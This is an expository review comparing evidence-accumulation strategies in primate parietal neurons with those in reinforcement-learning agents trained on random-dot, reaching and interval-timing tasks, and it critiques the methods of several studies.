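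When the experimenter varies the viewing time, longer viewing helps an integrator because noise averages out. It also helps an extrema detector, which has to guess if the stimulus ends before an extreme sample arrives, because this happens less often with longer viewing. With a threshold of 2 and a mean of 0.5, its accuracy would rise from 63% after five samples to 82% after twenty.

When observers choose when to answer, the snapshot strategy is easy to exclude because its timing doesn't depend on the strength of the evidence. Extrema detection is harder to exclude. Stine and colleagues fitted an integration model to the mean response times of a simulated extrema detector, and the fitted model then predicted the detector's accuracy very well. Comparing the full distributions of response times distinguished the models better, but it required a lot of data. With 1,000 trials per stimulus strength,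 the comparison strongly favoured the correct model in all but one of 200 simulated data sets. With 100 trials per strength, it did not strongly favour either model in 63 of 200.

Extrema detection's ability to mimic integration depends on two quantities that experimenters rarely know: the noise in each sample of evidence and the non-decision time. Extrema detection discards most of the evidence, so it needs less noisy samples to be as accurate as integration. It also decides sooner, so it needs a non-decision time that is typically 50–150 milliseconds longer to produce the same response times.

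Stine and colleagues therefore constrained both quantities in an experiment with six people. Each person did a reaction-time version of the random-dot task and a version where the experimenter set the viewing time, and a model had to fit both with the same sensitivity to motion. In separate trials with fully coherent motion, people answered as fast as they could, which gave an estimate of their non-decision time. Extrema detection failed at least one test in every person. Perfect integration described three people well, leaky integration with time constants of about 0.8 seconds described two more, and no model fitted the sixth. Six people are too few to show how common each strategy is, but the differences between them are a good reason to analyse trained agents individually before averaging over them.

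### Stimuli made of separate samples

The random-dot task makes the strategies harder to tell apart because the experimenter usually sets only the average motion and leaves the fluctuations to chance. *Temporal integration is a robust feature of perceptual decisions* (Hyafil, de la Rocha and colleagues, 2023), a reply to Stine and colleagues, reanalysed experiments that used separate samples of known strength. Two monkeys had judged sequences of seven motion pulses, nine people had judged sequences of tilted gratings, and five rats had compared the loudness of sounds on their left and right. The integration model fitted every subject's choices better than the extrema-detection or snapshot model did.

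On some trials, integration and extrema detection predict opposite choices. If six pulses each favour "right" by 1 and one pulse favours "left" by 3, the total favours "right" but the largest pulse favours "left". Without noise, an integrator would answer "right" and an extrema detector with a threshold of 2 would answer "left". Conflicts like this made up 2.6% of one monkey's trials and 5.5% of the other's. Both monkeys followed the total more often than the largest pulse, as did the people and the rats.

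To test the snapshot strategy, the researchers divided each sequence into an early and a late part. Suppose the early part strongly favours "right" and the late part is neutral. An integrator almost always answers "right". An observer that attends to one part at random answers "right" only 75% of the time, because it has to guess whenever it attends to the late part. The animals' and people's choices depended on the sum of the two parts, although the pattern was less clear in one monkey. Most of the people were also too accurate to be relying on one sample. Eight of the nine beat the snapshot model's best possible score, and six beat that of extrema detection.

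One test was meant to distinguish extrema detection from integration by the influence of weak samples, which should be small for an extrema detector. But the fitted detector had so much sensory noise that weak samples often crossed its threshold, and its predictions looked like those of integration. Researchers who study agents should therefore simulate a rival strategy on the same task before they treat a pattern as evidence against that strategy.

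The two papers make a good case that people and other mammals usually integrate evidence in such tasks. However, Hyafil and colleagues analysed only tasks in which the experimenter controlled the stimulus duration, and we cannot tell from choices alone which neurons store the accumulated evidence.

### Do single LIP neurons ramp or step?

An animal may accumulate evidence even if the neurons recorded from it do not ramp. *Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex reveal discrete steps during decision-making* (Latimer, Yates and colleagues, 2015) fitted two models to the single-trial spikes of 40 LIP neurons whose average activity ramped. In the ramping model, the underlying firing rate drifts and fluctuates until it reaches an upper bound. In the stepping model, the rate jumps once, and the strength of the motion influences when it jumps and whether it goes up or down. The stepping model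 fitted 31 of the 40 neurons better. It also captured some of the change in spike-count variance over time, whereas the ramping model predicted the variance less well than a constant would have.

Shadlen, Kiani and colleagues argued in *Comment on "Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex reveal discrete steps"* (2016) that steps do not fit other data. If a step marked the end of the decision, firing in slow trials should stay level until shortly before the saccade, but in reaction-time experiments it climbs throughout. If different neurons stepped at different times during the decision, more of them would already have stepped when later evidence arrived, so that evidence should change the firing less. In an experiment with a sequence of shapes instead of dots, later shapes did not change the firing less than earlier ones.

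They also thought the comparison between the stepping and ramping models was unfair, because the stepping model could place its step anywhere in a trial while the ramping model had to start at the same moment in every trial. The monkey probably used only 70 to 310 milliseconds of motion in trials that lasted 500 to 1,000 milliseconds, so accumulation could have started at different times. Latimer, Yates and colleagues replied in *Response to Comment on "Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex"* that the criticisms concerned extrapolations they had not made.

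In *Cause for pause before leaping to conclusions about stepping*, Zylberberg and Shadlen (2016) identified a more specific fault, which was that the ramping model had no lower bound. When the evidence pointed away from the target in the neuron's response field, the modelled rate kept falling towards zero, whereas the average rate in the recordings levelled off at about 10 spikes per second. They simulated neurons that ramped by design, and the method classified them correctly in all but one of the data sets. When they added a constant 10 spikes per second, which leaves the ramp unchanged, the method strongly favoured stepping.

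*Discrete Stepping and Nonlinear Ramping Dynamics Underlie Spiking Responses of LIP Neurons* (Zoltowski et al., 2019) gave the ramping model a baseline and a nonlinear output, and found that it then accounted for about as many neurons as the stepping model. In many neurons, the fitted state fluctuated so strongly that the difference between a noisy ramp and a step became hard to define. The original result thus depended heavily on how the researchers had specified the ramp. Fitting competing models to an agent's units carries the same risk if one model is more flexible in a way unrelated to the question.

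### Watching a single decision

A neuron that fires 20 spikes per second produces only one spike, on average, in 50 milliseconds, so its underlying rate is hard to estimate from a single trial. Averaging over many similar neurons in the same trial would help. But according to *Large-scale high-density brain-wide neural recording in nonhuman primates* (2025), LIP neurons with the same response field are not clustered together, which long prevented researchers from recording many of them at once.

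In *Direct observation of the neural computations underlying a single decision* (2024), Steinemann, Stine and colleagues used probes with hundreds of recording sites to record 54 to 203 LIP neurons simultaneously while two monkeys did the reaction-time version of the random-dot task. They reduced the activity at each moment to one number, a weighted sum over the neurons. One set of weights made this number approximate a straight ramp, another followed the direction in which activity varied most, and a third averaged the neurons whose response fields contained one of the targets. With all three, the number wandered up and down on single trials instead of climbing smoothly.

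This is what a running sum of noisy evidence should do, and its statistics are easy to predict. The variance across trials grows in proportion to the number of samples. The correlation between the sum after $i$ samples and the sum after a larger number $j$ is

$$\rho_{ij} = \sqrt{i/j}$$

That gives a correlation of 0.71 between the first and second sums, 0.91 between the fifth and sixth, and 0.41 between the first and sixth. The recorded signal followed this pattern closely over the first 300 milliseconds of accumulation, after the researchers allowed for smoothing and an unknown amount of unrelated variance. In the staircase example, by contrast, the standard deviation across trials rises to 15 spikes per second when half the trials have stepped, then returns to zero.

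Among trials with the same motion, the monkey was also more likely to choose the corresponding target, and chose it sooner, when the signal was higher. Later values of the signal predicted this behavior better than earlier ones, and the earlier values added little once the later ones were known, as expected if each value is a running sum that includes the earlier ones.

This is strong evidence that the LIP population carries a running sum during individual decisions. It does not show what each neuron does, because neurons that step at different moments of the same trial can together form a gradual signal, as Latimer and colleagues had already noted. It also does not show that the monkey needs LIP to decide, which researchers have tested by inactivating the area.

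Steinemann and colleagues found another group of LIP neurons whose response fields covered the dots. These neurons followed the momentary evidence, and the motion began to affect their activity about 100 milliseconds before it affected the accumulating neurons. The researchers identified both groups with separate tests of what each neuron responded to. They caution that general methods for analysing populations would have found the running sum without revealing that different neurons represented the momentary evidence and the sum. Someone who decodes accumulated evidence from an agent's whole hidden state could likewise miss that some units hold the latest sample and others the sum.

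### When the dynamics change during a decision

Accumulation may be only the first phase of a decision. Luo, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Transitions in dynamical regime and neural mode during perceptual decisions*, recorded from the frontal cortex and striatum of rats that heard clicks on both sides and turned towards the side with more. They used a deep-learning method to estimate the rule

$$\dot{z} = F(z, u) + \eta$$

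where $z$ is a summary of the population's activity in a few dimensions, $\dot{z}$ its rate of change, $u$ the incoming clicks and $\eta$ noise. $F(z, 0)$ describes how activity changes without clicks, and $F(z, u) - F(z, 0)$ is what the clicks add. Early in a trial, the clicks dominated and pushed the activity in one direction. Later, the activity moved mostly by itself, in a largely perpendicular direction, and clicks had little effect on it.

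The researchers proposed that the rat commits to a choice when the dynamics change. They used a simpler model to estimate the time of this change in about 35% of trials, then checked which clicks had influenced the rat. Clicks before the change affected the choice, but later clicks had almost no influence. The change could come a second or more before the rat moved. This is good support for the proposal, but the 35% are not a random sample, because the method detected the change more often when the evidence was strong. Hesitant decisions may end differently.

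The simpler model also suggests how ramps and steps can coexist. In it, every neuron reflects the same accumulated evidence, but with one weight before commitment and another after it. A neuron with equal weights ramps to a level and stays there, while the activity of a neuron whose first weight is close to zero resembles a step. *Cortical circuit-based lossless neural integrator for perceptual decision-making* (Lee, Tsunada and colleagues, 2022) simulates a circuit in which a patch of activity moves from neuron to neuron as evidence arrives, much like the sequences in the mouse hippocampus. The neurons that read out the patch's position ramp as a population, but individually they show patterns resembling steps or ramps. A stepping unit in an agent is therefore not evidence that the agent as a whole works without accumulating evidence.

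### Comparing an agent with an uncertain benchmark

A researcher who finds a ramp in an agent and concludes from LIP that the agent accumulates evidence is inferring both that the ramp in LIP reflects accumulation and that the agent shares LIP's mechanism. If the researcher is 80% sure of the first inference and 70% sure of the second, and the two are independent, the chance that both are true is 56%. A closer match between agent and brain can increase confidence in the second inference but not in the first.

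Recordings of single decisions have made the first inference fairly secure for LIP and the random-dot task. It is weaker for brain areas where the evidence still consists of ramps in averaged activity. Even in LIP, the signal may depend on how the monkey reports its choice. Zylberberg and Shadlen (2026) ask in *Behavioral demands organize a decision process into distinct yet coordinated neural representations* whether the low-dimensional signal appears only when the animal reports its decision with a single action.

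Researchers can examine the mechanism more directly in an agent. They can read the activity of every unit in a single trial instead of inferring it from a few spikes or a small sample of neurons. They also know the delays built into the agent and can calculate how accurate the best single-sample strategy would be on its stimuli, which greatly reduces the uncertainty that can lead them to mistake extrema detection for integration. They can also set $x_t$ to zero in the network's equations to see how the hidden state changes without input, whereas Luo and colleagues had to estimate this from spikes.

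Researchers can also run the agent through the same trial twice with one sample changed. If the third sample is 0.8 instead of 0.3, a perfect accumulator's running sum still differs by 0.5 ten steps later. If the agent leaks 10% per step, the difference has shrunk to 0.17. If it is a pure extrema detector with a threshold of 2, the change has no effect, because neither value reaches the threshold. Nobody can run this test on a monkey, because a trial can't be repeated with exactly the same internal noise. Inspecting a single trial can still mislead, because a unit that only tracks elapsed time also climbs smoothly. Distinguishing it from an accumulator requires trials with different evidence.

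## An agent trained to judge moving dots

Wispinski and colleagues trained agents on the random-dot task and could inspect every unit in them. They used this access mainly to repeat analyses that neuroscientists run on monkeys, and concluded that the agents decide much as primates do. Wispinski's doctoral thesis, *Adaptive decision making in dynamic environments by artificial and biological agents* (2023), describes the same experiments and includes a few results that the later paper omits, some of which weaken the paper's conclusions.

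### From pixels to a choice

The agents watch a video with seven dots in each 55-by-55-pixel frame. As in many monkey experiments, three sets of dots alternate, so the dots in frame 1 reappear in frame 4. When a set reappears, each dot has either moved three pixels in the trial's direction, with a probability equal to the coherence, or landed at a random place. At 3.2% coherence, the lowest nonzero level in training, none of the seven dots moves coherently about 80% of the time a set reappears. A single reappearance is therefore poor evidence of the direction, so the agent has a reason to wait for more.

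At each step the agent receives the latest four frames, just enough to show one displacement. Its first layer slides 64 filters over them, each covering five by five pixels in all four frames. The layer sets negative results to zero, then adds up each filter's output over the whole image, which leaves 64 numbers. The researchers call these the CNN units, after convolutional neural networks, which use such filters.

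A filter could detect rightward motion with a weight of 1 on one pixel in the oldest frame, a weight of 1 three pixels further right in the newest frame, and an offset of −1. Its output is positive only where dots occupy both places, so the sum over the image counts the pairs of dots that fit rightward motion, including accidental pairs. If negative results were not set to zero, the sum would depend only on the number of dots in each frame, which is always seven, so it would be the same whatever the motion.

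A layer of 128 LSTM units receives the 64 numbers, along with signals for whether the task is on, the agent's last action and its last reward. The layer's state starts every trial at zero. The layer's output passes through another layer of 128 units to the actor, which gives the probabilities of "left", "right" and "wait", and to the critic. Some agents acted 60 times per second, once per video frame. Others acted 180 times per second, receiving each frame three times in a row. These faster agents were harder to train, but they showed in finer detail how activity changes within a trial.

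The CNN units have no memory beyond four frames, so they can encode momentary evidence but can't accumulate it over a trial. Any accumulation has to happen in the LSTM layer. Wispinski and colleagues treat the CNN and LSTM layers as rough analogues of MT and LIP, and they found encoding in the CNN layer and signs of accumulation in the LSTM layer. The agents had to learn both computations, but their architecture allowed only this order.

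### How reward teaches an agent to wait

A correct answer during the motion earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one earned 0. The agents also learned to wait for the dots to appear before answering, although the paper gives the reward for answering too early as positive in one place and negative in another.

Proximal policy optimisation, the training method, starts from the prediction errors $\delta_t$ and combines them into an estimate of how much better an action turned out than the critic expected:

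$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + (\gamma\lambda)\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

With the researchers' settings of $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\lambda = 0.95$, an error ten steps later still counts for 54% of its size. A correct answer can therefore also make the agent more likely to repeat the "wait" actions that came before it. The actor's weights change so as to increase

$$L_\pi = \hat{E}_t\left[\min\left(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\right)\right]$$

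where $\hat{E}_t$ is an average over time steps and $\rho_t$ is the action's new probability divided by its old one. The limit $\epsilon$ began at 0.2 and shrank to zero during training. If "wait" had a probability of 50% and turned out better than expected, raising it to 60% would increase $L_\pi$, but raising it further in the same update would not.

The discount factor $\gamma$ determines how much waiting reduces the reward. The researchers built a simple accumulator by hand, which was right 80.3% of the time with one displacement, 86.2% with two and 89.1% with three. If each displacement takes one step, an observer with $\gamma = 0.96$ should stop after two, because a third would lower the expected discounted reward from 0.83 to 0.82. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a third would raise it from 0.85 to 0.87.

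Wispinski and colleagues trained 15 agents at each of several discount factors ($\gamma$). As expected, agents with a higher $\gamma$ answered later and more accurately. This resembles the speed-accuracy tradeoff in monkeys, but each agent's $\gamma$ was fixed, whereas Hanks and colleagues' monkeys adjusted their tradeoff when the reward schedule changed. Wispinski and colleagues compared only the behaviour of these agents, so their results don't show whether the faster agents start closer to a threshold or stop at a lower one.

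### Why beating one sample does not establish accumulation

The ten standard 60 Hz agents reached an average accuracy of 93.3%, compared with 80.3% for the hand-built model using one displacement. They passed 80.3% after about a million training steps, or roughly 4.6 hours of video. The researchers conclude that the agents used several samples of motion before answering.

That is probably right, but an agent can consider several samples without adding them up. An extrema detector, for example, can beat the line by waiting for an unusually clear sample, and Stine and colleagues had already shown that its behaviour can closely resemble an accumulator's. The line also depends on the two motion filters in the hand-built model. Wispinski and colleagues call its accuracy the maximum for one displacement, but they don't prove that no better filter exists.

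The study's own control agents confirm that the line can't separate the two mechanisms. Nine agents had an ordinary layer with the same number of units in place of the LSTM layer. They learned faster than the recurrent agents and also finished well above 80.3%. Their choices and response times depended on coherence in a similar way.

These agents carry no evidence from one step to the next except in the four frames of their input. They also receive their last action and reward, but while an agent is waiting these are always "wait" and zero. The researchers infer extrema detection from the activity of the units, but the design already rules out accumulation over a trial. The agents are therefore also useful for showing what unit activity looks like when an agent certainly doesn't accumulate evidence.

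The activity of the unit shown in the paper barely changed until the last step before the response, then jumped. An extrema detector should produce this pattern. In the earlier example, the detector has a threshold of 2 and the samples average 0.5. In trials that end with the correct answer, the final sample averages 2.44 and the samples before it average 0.38, however many there are. An accumulator would approach its final level over several steps, as the example LSTM unit in the recurrent agent did.

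This contrast is the paper's best support for the claim that the recurrent agents accumulate evidence. It also makes them more like animals, since Hyafil and colleagues found that integration fits animals' choices better than extrema detection does. However, the contrast comes from one unit in one agent of each kind. According to the thesis, even the recurrent agent made its easiest decisions, at 100% coherence, from a single step of motion, so the two kinds of agent may not differ on those trials.

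The paper reports only that the two kinds of agent had similar sensitivity. Comparing their accuracy at the same average response time could have been more informative, because an accumulator needs fewer samples than an extrema detector to reach the same accuracy.

### Training without noise

Another nine agents kept their LSTM layer but trained only on dots at 100% coherence. Their average accuracy on noisy motion did not differ significantly from the 80.3% line. Wispinski and colleagues take this as a sign that noise in the environment is necessary for primate-like decisions to emerge reliably.

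When every displacement clearly shows the direction, an agent gains nothing by waiting and loses some of its discounted reward, so it learns to answer at once. It keeps doing so when the motion becomes noisy. The experiment shows that agents need a reason to wait. It reveals little about whether an agent that had to wait for some other reason would accumulate evidence.

Not all nine agents matched the average. According to Wispinski, two developed accumulator-like activity, although less clearly than agents trained with noise. The thesis suggests that their filters were still poor early in training, so the LSTM layer received a noisy signal even though the dots were perfectly coherent. If so, noise inside the agent acted like noise in the stimulus. The group's foraging agents also seemed to accumulate, although their environment contained no deliberate noise. Wispinski speculates that the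 varied views in a three-dimensional world had the same effect. Noise in the stimulus thus makes accumulation more likely, but on this evidence it isn't necessary.

### What the selective units show

Wispinski and colleagues examined all the units in ten 180 Hz agents. On average, 75% of the CNN units had a steady level of activity that depended on coherence, as in MT. In 72.9% of the LSTM units, activity changed after motion onset by an amount that depended on coherence, a pattern the researchers compare to the buildup of firing in LIP. They tested leftward and rightward motion separately and counted a unit if either test was significant, a criterion that less than 10% of units would meet by chance.

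The percentages are harder to interpret because of how the units respond to the two directions:

| Significant relation to coherence | CNN units | LSTM units |
|---|---|---|
| Leftward motion only | 4.2% | 3.6% |
| Rightward motion only | 7.5% | 3.3% |
| Both directions | 63.3% | 66.0% |
| Neither | 25.0% | 27.1% |

A unit that is selective for both directions may become more active with stronger rightward motion and less active with stronger leftward motion, as a running sum of evidence should. It may also become more active with stronger motion in either direction. Such a unit could help the agent decide when to stop, but not which answer to give. The paper shows an example of this second kind. In the thesis, Wispinski left such units out of an experiment that altered single units, because there was no prediction of how they would affect the decision. The paper doesn't say how many there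 are, so based on the published numbers, the share of LSTM units that distinguish left from right could be anywhere from about 7% to 73%.

The timing of the measurement is a bigger problem. For each LSTM unit, the researchers took the difference between its activity at motion onset and after the first full step of motion. With dots that reappear three frames later, that step comes about 50 milliseconds after onset. By then the agent has seen only one displacement, so it has not yet had a series of displacements to add up.

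A unit that encodes only the latest sample would also pass this test, because its activity jumps when the motion appears and jumps more when the motion is stronger. Hanks and colleagues avoided this problem in monkeys by starting their window later. For an agent, the window could start after the first displacement and cover the next few displacements.

The figure of 72.9% thus shows that motion strength quickly affects most LSTM units, but it doesn't show how many of them accumulate. The paper doesn't give the percentage of units that passed the same test in the layer that replaced the LSTM. If many of them had passed, that would have shown that the test doesn't detect accumulation.

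### A falling threshold, or an overshoot

When the researchers aligned the LSTM units' activity to the time of the response, some units seemed to reach or exceed a common level, as LIP neurons do. The pattern best fit a threshold that falls during the trial. This would make sense because, if an agent has watched for a long time without reaching a decision, the coherence is probably low, so waiting longer will add little information while discounting keeps reducing the value of the reward.

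But a fixed threshold could produce a similar pattern, because the agents receive evidence in discrete steps and have no delays. For example, an accumulator might stop once its sum reaches 3. Strong motion might give a first sample of 5, which ends the trial with the sum at 5, while under weak motion the sum rises in small steps and ends just above 3. Activity at the response is then higher in fast trials than in slow ones, as it would be if the threshold fell over time. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by looking at the sum one step before the response, or by comparing fast and slow trials in which the last sample had the same size.

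### Decoding changes of mind

People and monkeys sometimes lean towards one answer and then give the other. To look for this in an agent, Wispinski and colleagues trained a decoder, a logistic regression that predicts the agent's choice from the activity of the LSTM layer. Its output is the log odds of "right" over "left":

$$DV = \log\frac{P(\text{right} \mid r)}{P(\text{left} \mid r)} = \beta_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \beta_i\, r_i(t)$$

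Here $r_i(t)$ is the activity of unit $i$ at time $t$, rescaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The researchers obtained the weights $\beta_i$ only from the step on which the agent responded, then applied them to every other step.

The researchers counted only some changes of sign. They used 2.2, the average DV at motion onset across trials, as the dividing line instead of zero. If the agent finally answered "left", the DV had to have been above 12.2 at some point for at least four steps in a row. If it answered "right", the same margin of 10 meant the DV had to have been below −7.8. They report that most other values for these restrictions gave similar results.

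The agent's changes of mind were more frequent when the motion was weak, and they more often corrected an error than introduced one. In *Decoding and perturbing decision states in real time*, Peixoto, Verhein and colleagues (2021) found both patterns in two monkeys. They also found that changes of mind were more common early in a trial than late, which Wispinski and colleagues did not test in the agent.

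Peixoto and colleagues recorded from the motor and premotor cortex, which control movement, not from LIP. The LSTM layer therefore stands in for LIP in one part of the paper and for motor areas in another. Peixoto and colleagues also note that their decoder picks up every signal that predicts the choice, not only accumulated evidence.

They did much more to show that the decoded DV predicted the monkey's choices. While the monkey watched the dots, a computer calculated the DV from the latest neural activity and stopped the stimulus when the DV reached a set value, and the monkey then had to choose. In one of these experiments, covering 5,876 trials, the predicted probability of each choice differed from its actual frequency by less than two percentage points on average. When the DV was 3, the monkey chose the predicted side about 95% of the time.

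The agent's DV can't be the log odds of a "right" choice throughout the trial. At motion onset, before any evidence has arrived, a value of 2.2 implies odds of nine to one for "right", yet the agent's choices were split almost evenly, with 50.9% going to the more frequent side. A value of 12.2 would imply odds of about 200,000 to one. The decoder was trained on the agent's states at the moment of the response, when those that lead to "left" and "right" should be easy to separate, and its scale does not carry over to earlier steps. The researchers could have calibrated it as Peixoto and colleagues did, by stopping the dots when the DV reached a given value and making the agent choose.

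The two regularities are also weaker evidence of accumulation than they seem. Suppose we use the extrema detector with a threshold of 2 again, and count a change of mind whenever an earlier sample was beyond 1 on the side opposite to the final choice. With a mean of 0.5, 42% of trials contain a corrective change and 7% an erroneous one. With a mean of 1, these fall to 12% and under 1%. An agent with no memory would therefore show both regularities if the decoder followed the latest sample.

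The four-step rule makes this explanation less likely. At 180 Hz a frame lasts three steps, so a single stray sample wouldn't count as a change of mind. If it takes two in a row, the detector with a mean of 0.5 makes corrective changes in only 4% of trials and erroneous ones in 3%. Wispinski and colleagues found that a clear majority of changes were corrective, which fits accumulation better. Running the decoder on an agent without recurrence would have tested this directly.

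### Reaching for the answer

Eye movements are too quick to show a change of mind, but an arm can turn towards the other target mid-reach. Wispinski and colleagues therefore trained ten more agents to touch one of two targets by controlling the shoulder and elbow of a simulated arm. They compared these agents with 13 people who each did about 400 trials of a similar task on a real screen.

When the motion was weak, both the people and the agents took more curved paths and changed direction more often. These changes corrected errors more often than they caused them. The difference was clear for the people ($p = 0.00003$), but for the agents it was barely significant, and only in a one-sided test ($p = 0.048$). A two-sided test would give about 0.096.

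The training may also have encouraged such movements. To help the agents learn, the researchers gave them a small bonus on every step for having the fingertip further forward. This rewarded an agent for setting off before it had decided, which leaves more time to change course. The researchers don't report whether agents trained without the bonus changed their minds as often.

The people rated their confidence after each answer. Agents can't do this, so the researchers used the critic's prediction of reward just before the fingertip touched a target. This prediction rose with coherence, much as people's ratings did. That is expected because almost all the remaining reward at that moment is 1 for a correct answer or 0 for a wrong one, so a well-trained critic should output roughly the probability of being correct. The people, by contrast, received no feedback on their answers.

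Comparing trials with the same coherence would be more informative. If the critic's output were lower before wrong answers than before right ones, it would reflect the evidence the agent had seen on that trial, not just the average difficulty. Even then, only the researcher could use it as a measure of confidence, because the critic does not influence a trained agent's movements.

### Which results rest on a single agent

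The paper's figures place the agents' curves next to curves from monkeys, which the researchers adapted from published work. They didn't fit the agents to neural data or calculate a score for the similarity, so readers have to judge the match by eye. The human reaching data are the only biological data that they collected themselves. The number of agents behind each result also varies:

| Result | Agents or units behind it | Biological comparison |
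|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and response times | 10 agents of each main type | Published behaviour of one monkey |
| Selectivity for coherence | All CNN and LSTM units in 10 agents | None for the percentages |
| Activity over time | One CNN unit and one LSTM unit in one agent | Published averages from MT and LIP |
| Jump on the last step without recurrence | One unit in one agent | None |
| Decoded changes of mind | One agent | Published results of Peixoto and colleagues |
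| Reaching and confidence | 10 agents | 13 people |

Wispinski and colleagues say that the decoding results extend to all the models they analysed and that the dynamics were robust across random starting weights, and there is no particular reason to doubt this. But the traces that look most like LIP come from one unit chosen as an example from a layer of 128, so they may not be typical. The averages over all units avoid this selection problem, but they rely on the slope test, which an encoding unit would also pass.

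### What an LSTM makes likely in advance

Even an untrained LSTM layer can produce a short ramp, because its cell state adds new content to old. If all its gates stay at 0.5 and the candidate content jumps from 0 to a constant $g$ when the motion starts, the cell state is $0.5g$ after one step, $0.75g$ after two and $0.875g$ after three, and levels off at $g$. Stronger input gives a steeper ramp, so the slope may depend on coherence even before training, though training still has to lengthen this memory and connect it to the actor. The paper reports no untrained agents, so we can't tell how much of the 72.9% is due to learning.

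Wispinski and colleagues acknowledge that accumulation may seem unsurprising, since theorists consider it the optimal solution to several tasks of this kind. They respond that two simple changes prevented it from emerging reliably, even though the agents could still do the task.

An agent can learn the task without accumulating evidence across samples. The agents without recurrence did well by relying on extreme samples, and the recurrent agents could have done the same. If they accumulated evidence instead, the reward must have favoured accumulation, presumably because it gives the same accuracy sooner.

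The two controls address the worry about the LSTM less well. One removed the memory that accumulation requires, and the other removed the reason to use it. Neither shows what happens in an agent that has a reason to remember but a memory less suited to running sums. Before looking at a single unit, someone who knew the architecture and the reward might have been 90% sure that the agents would accumulate evidence. If a ramp is 1.5 times as likely in an accumulator as in an agent that does something else, finding one would raise that confidence only to 93%.

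The result would be more surprising if it held with plain recurrent units, or with the LSTM's forget gates capped at 0.5 so that a single unit loses most of its content within a few steps. To accumulate evidence for longer than that, the agent would have to hold it through connections between units. If agents with very different kinds of memory all learned to accumulate evidence, the task would explain this better than the LSTM does.

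## Agents trained to time, forage, count and remember

Researchers have also compared trained agents with animals on tasks other than judging moving dots, including choosing between amounts of juice, reproducing time intervals, leaving depleted food patches, counting towers and remembering cues in a maze. In each comparison, only some of the agents' activity resembled neural recordings, and the mismatches often reveal more about the agents' mechanisms than the matches do.

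### An early set of reward-trained networks

Song and colleagues built each agent from two recurrent networks, usually with 100 units each. The decision network is the actor, and the value network is the critic, which receives the decision network's activity and the chosen actions as input. Both use a variant of the gated recurrent unit (GRU), a two-gate relative of the LSTM. In this variant, one gate sets how quickly a unit's activity changes, and the other sets how much input the unit gets from the rest of the network.

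The researchers trained agents on simplified versions of several animal experiments. In one, the agent had to decide which of two noisy inputs was stronger, much as a monkey judges moving dots. It reached the target accuracy after about 7,000 trials. Activity in the decision network's units rose more steeply when the evidence was stronger. Many units also had mixed selectivity, meaning their activity depended on several task variables at once, as it typically does in neurons in higher cortical areas.

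Another experiment copied a task in which rats judge the rate of flashes, clicks or both. If flashes and clicks give independent estimates with standard deviations $\sigma_v$ and $\sigma_c$, the best way of combining them has a standard deviation $\sigma_{vc}$ that satisfies

$$\frac{1}{\sigma_{vc}^2} = \frac{1}{\sigma_v^2} + \frac{1}{\sigma_c^2}$$

One trained agent had values of 2.12 for flashes and 2.10 for clicks. From these, the formula predicts 1.49 for both together, and the agent's value was 1.45. Rats also combine flashes and clicks almost optimally.

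In a third experiment, the agent could sometimes decline to judge the stimulus and take a smaller but certain reward. It took this option more often when the evidence was weak or brief. When it turned the option down, it was more accurate than on trials with the same coherence but without the option. Its decision whether to take the certain reward therefore depended on the evidence it had seen on that trial, not only on how difficult such trials usually are. Monkeys behave the same way.

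The comparison with the orbitofrontal cortex, an area involved in representing rewards, comes from a task in which the agent chose between amounts of two juices. About 20% of the active units in the value network tracked the value of the chosen option, about 60% tracked the value of one of the offers, and about 20% tracked the choice itself. Neuroscientists had found neurons of the same three types in monkeys, and Song and colleagues call the resemblance striking.

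Finding all three types is roughly what one would expect from how the agent works. The value network is trained to predict reward, which in this task is the value of the chosen option, and it receives the activity of the decision network, which has to represent the offers and the choice. The proportions of the three types could be more informative, but the researchers do not compare them with those in monkeys.

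They also claim that an agent needs the value network to learn reliably, but that a trained agent chooses without it. This fits experiments in which inactivating the orbitofrontal cortex impaired animals' reports of confidence but not the accuracy of their decisions.

Song and colleagues say their networks show "many, but not all, features present in electrophysiological recordings". They don't list the missing features, so readers can't tell whether these are minor details or evidence of a different mechanism.

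### Two ways to keep time

Deverett, Faulkner and colleagues (2019), in *Interval timing in deep reinforcement learning agents*, adapted a task that Mehrdad Jazayeri and Michael Shadlen had given to monkeys. On a simulated screen, a "Ready" flash and a "Set" flash mark the start and end of an interval of 0.17 to 1.67 seconds. The agent must then wait equally long before moving its gaze to a target. Some agents had a layer of 128 LSTM units, while others had a non-recurrent layer of the same size.

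The recurrent agents were almost perfectly accurate, even for intervals that were not in their training. The researchers summarised the LSTM layer's activity with the first principal component of its cell states, which is the weighted sum of units that varies most. This component rose steadily after "Ready", began to fall at "Set", and returned to its starting level after the same amount of time had passed again.

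Deverett and colleagues note that the agent's activity closely resembles that of neurons Jazayeri and Shadlen had recorded in monkeys' parietal cortex. They judged this by eye, comparing a summary of a whole layer of the agent's network with the activity of neurons. Unlike an hourglass, a clock could also start from the same level at every "Set" and run faster when the interval was short. A closer comparison would test whether the starting level or the speed depends on the interval, in both the agent and the monkey.

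*Temporal Production Signals in Parietal Cortex* (Schneider and Ghose, 2012) found that LIP activity also tracked the passage of time, precisely enough to explain when monkeys made self-timed eye movements. An agent's units that resemble LIP neurons could therefore be tracking evidence, time or both.

The agents without recurrence also learned the task, though more slowly and less accurately. Their mistakes were more like people's. They made the shortest intervals too long and the longest too short, and their timing varied more for longer intervals. *A cerebellar mechanism for learning prior distributions of time intervals* describes the same bias towards the average in humans and monkeys.

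The bias is a sensible response to noisy measurements. Suppose someone measures an interval as 100 frames, and the true length is 80, 90 or 100 frames with probabilities of 20%, 30% and 50%. Longer intervals do not occur in the task. The best estimate is the average, 93 frames, which is shorter than the measurement. Deverett and colleagues found that a model that estimates intervals this way, developed for humans and monkeys, roughly fitted the errors of the agents without recurrence.

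These agents had no internal memory, so they kept time by moving their gaze. After "Ready", their gaze moved along a fixed path, and its position showed how much time had passed. At "Set", it switched to another path that reached the target at about the right time. Rats in another laboratory had learned to time an interval similarly, by performing a fixed sequence of movements. The recurrent agents, by contrast, kept their gaze near the centre until after "Set".

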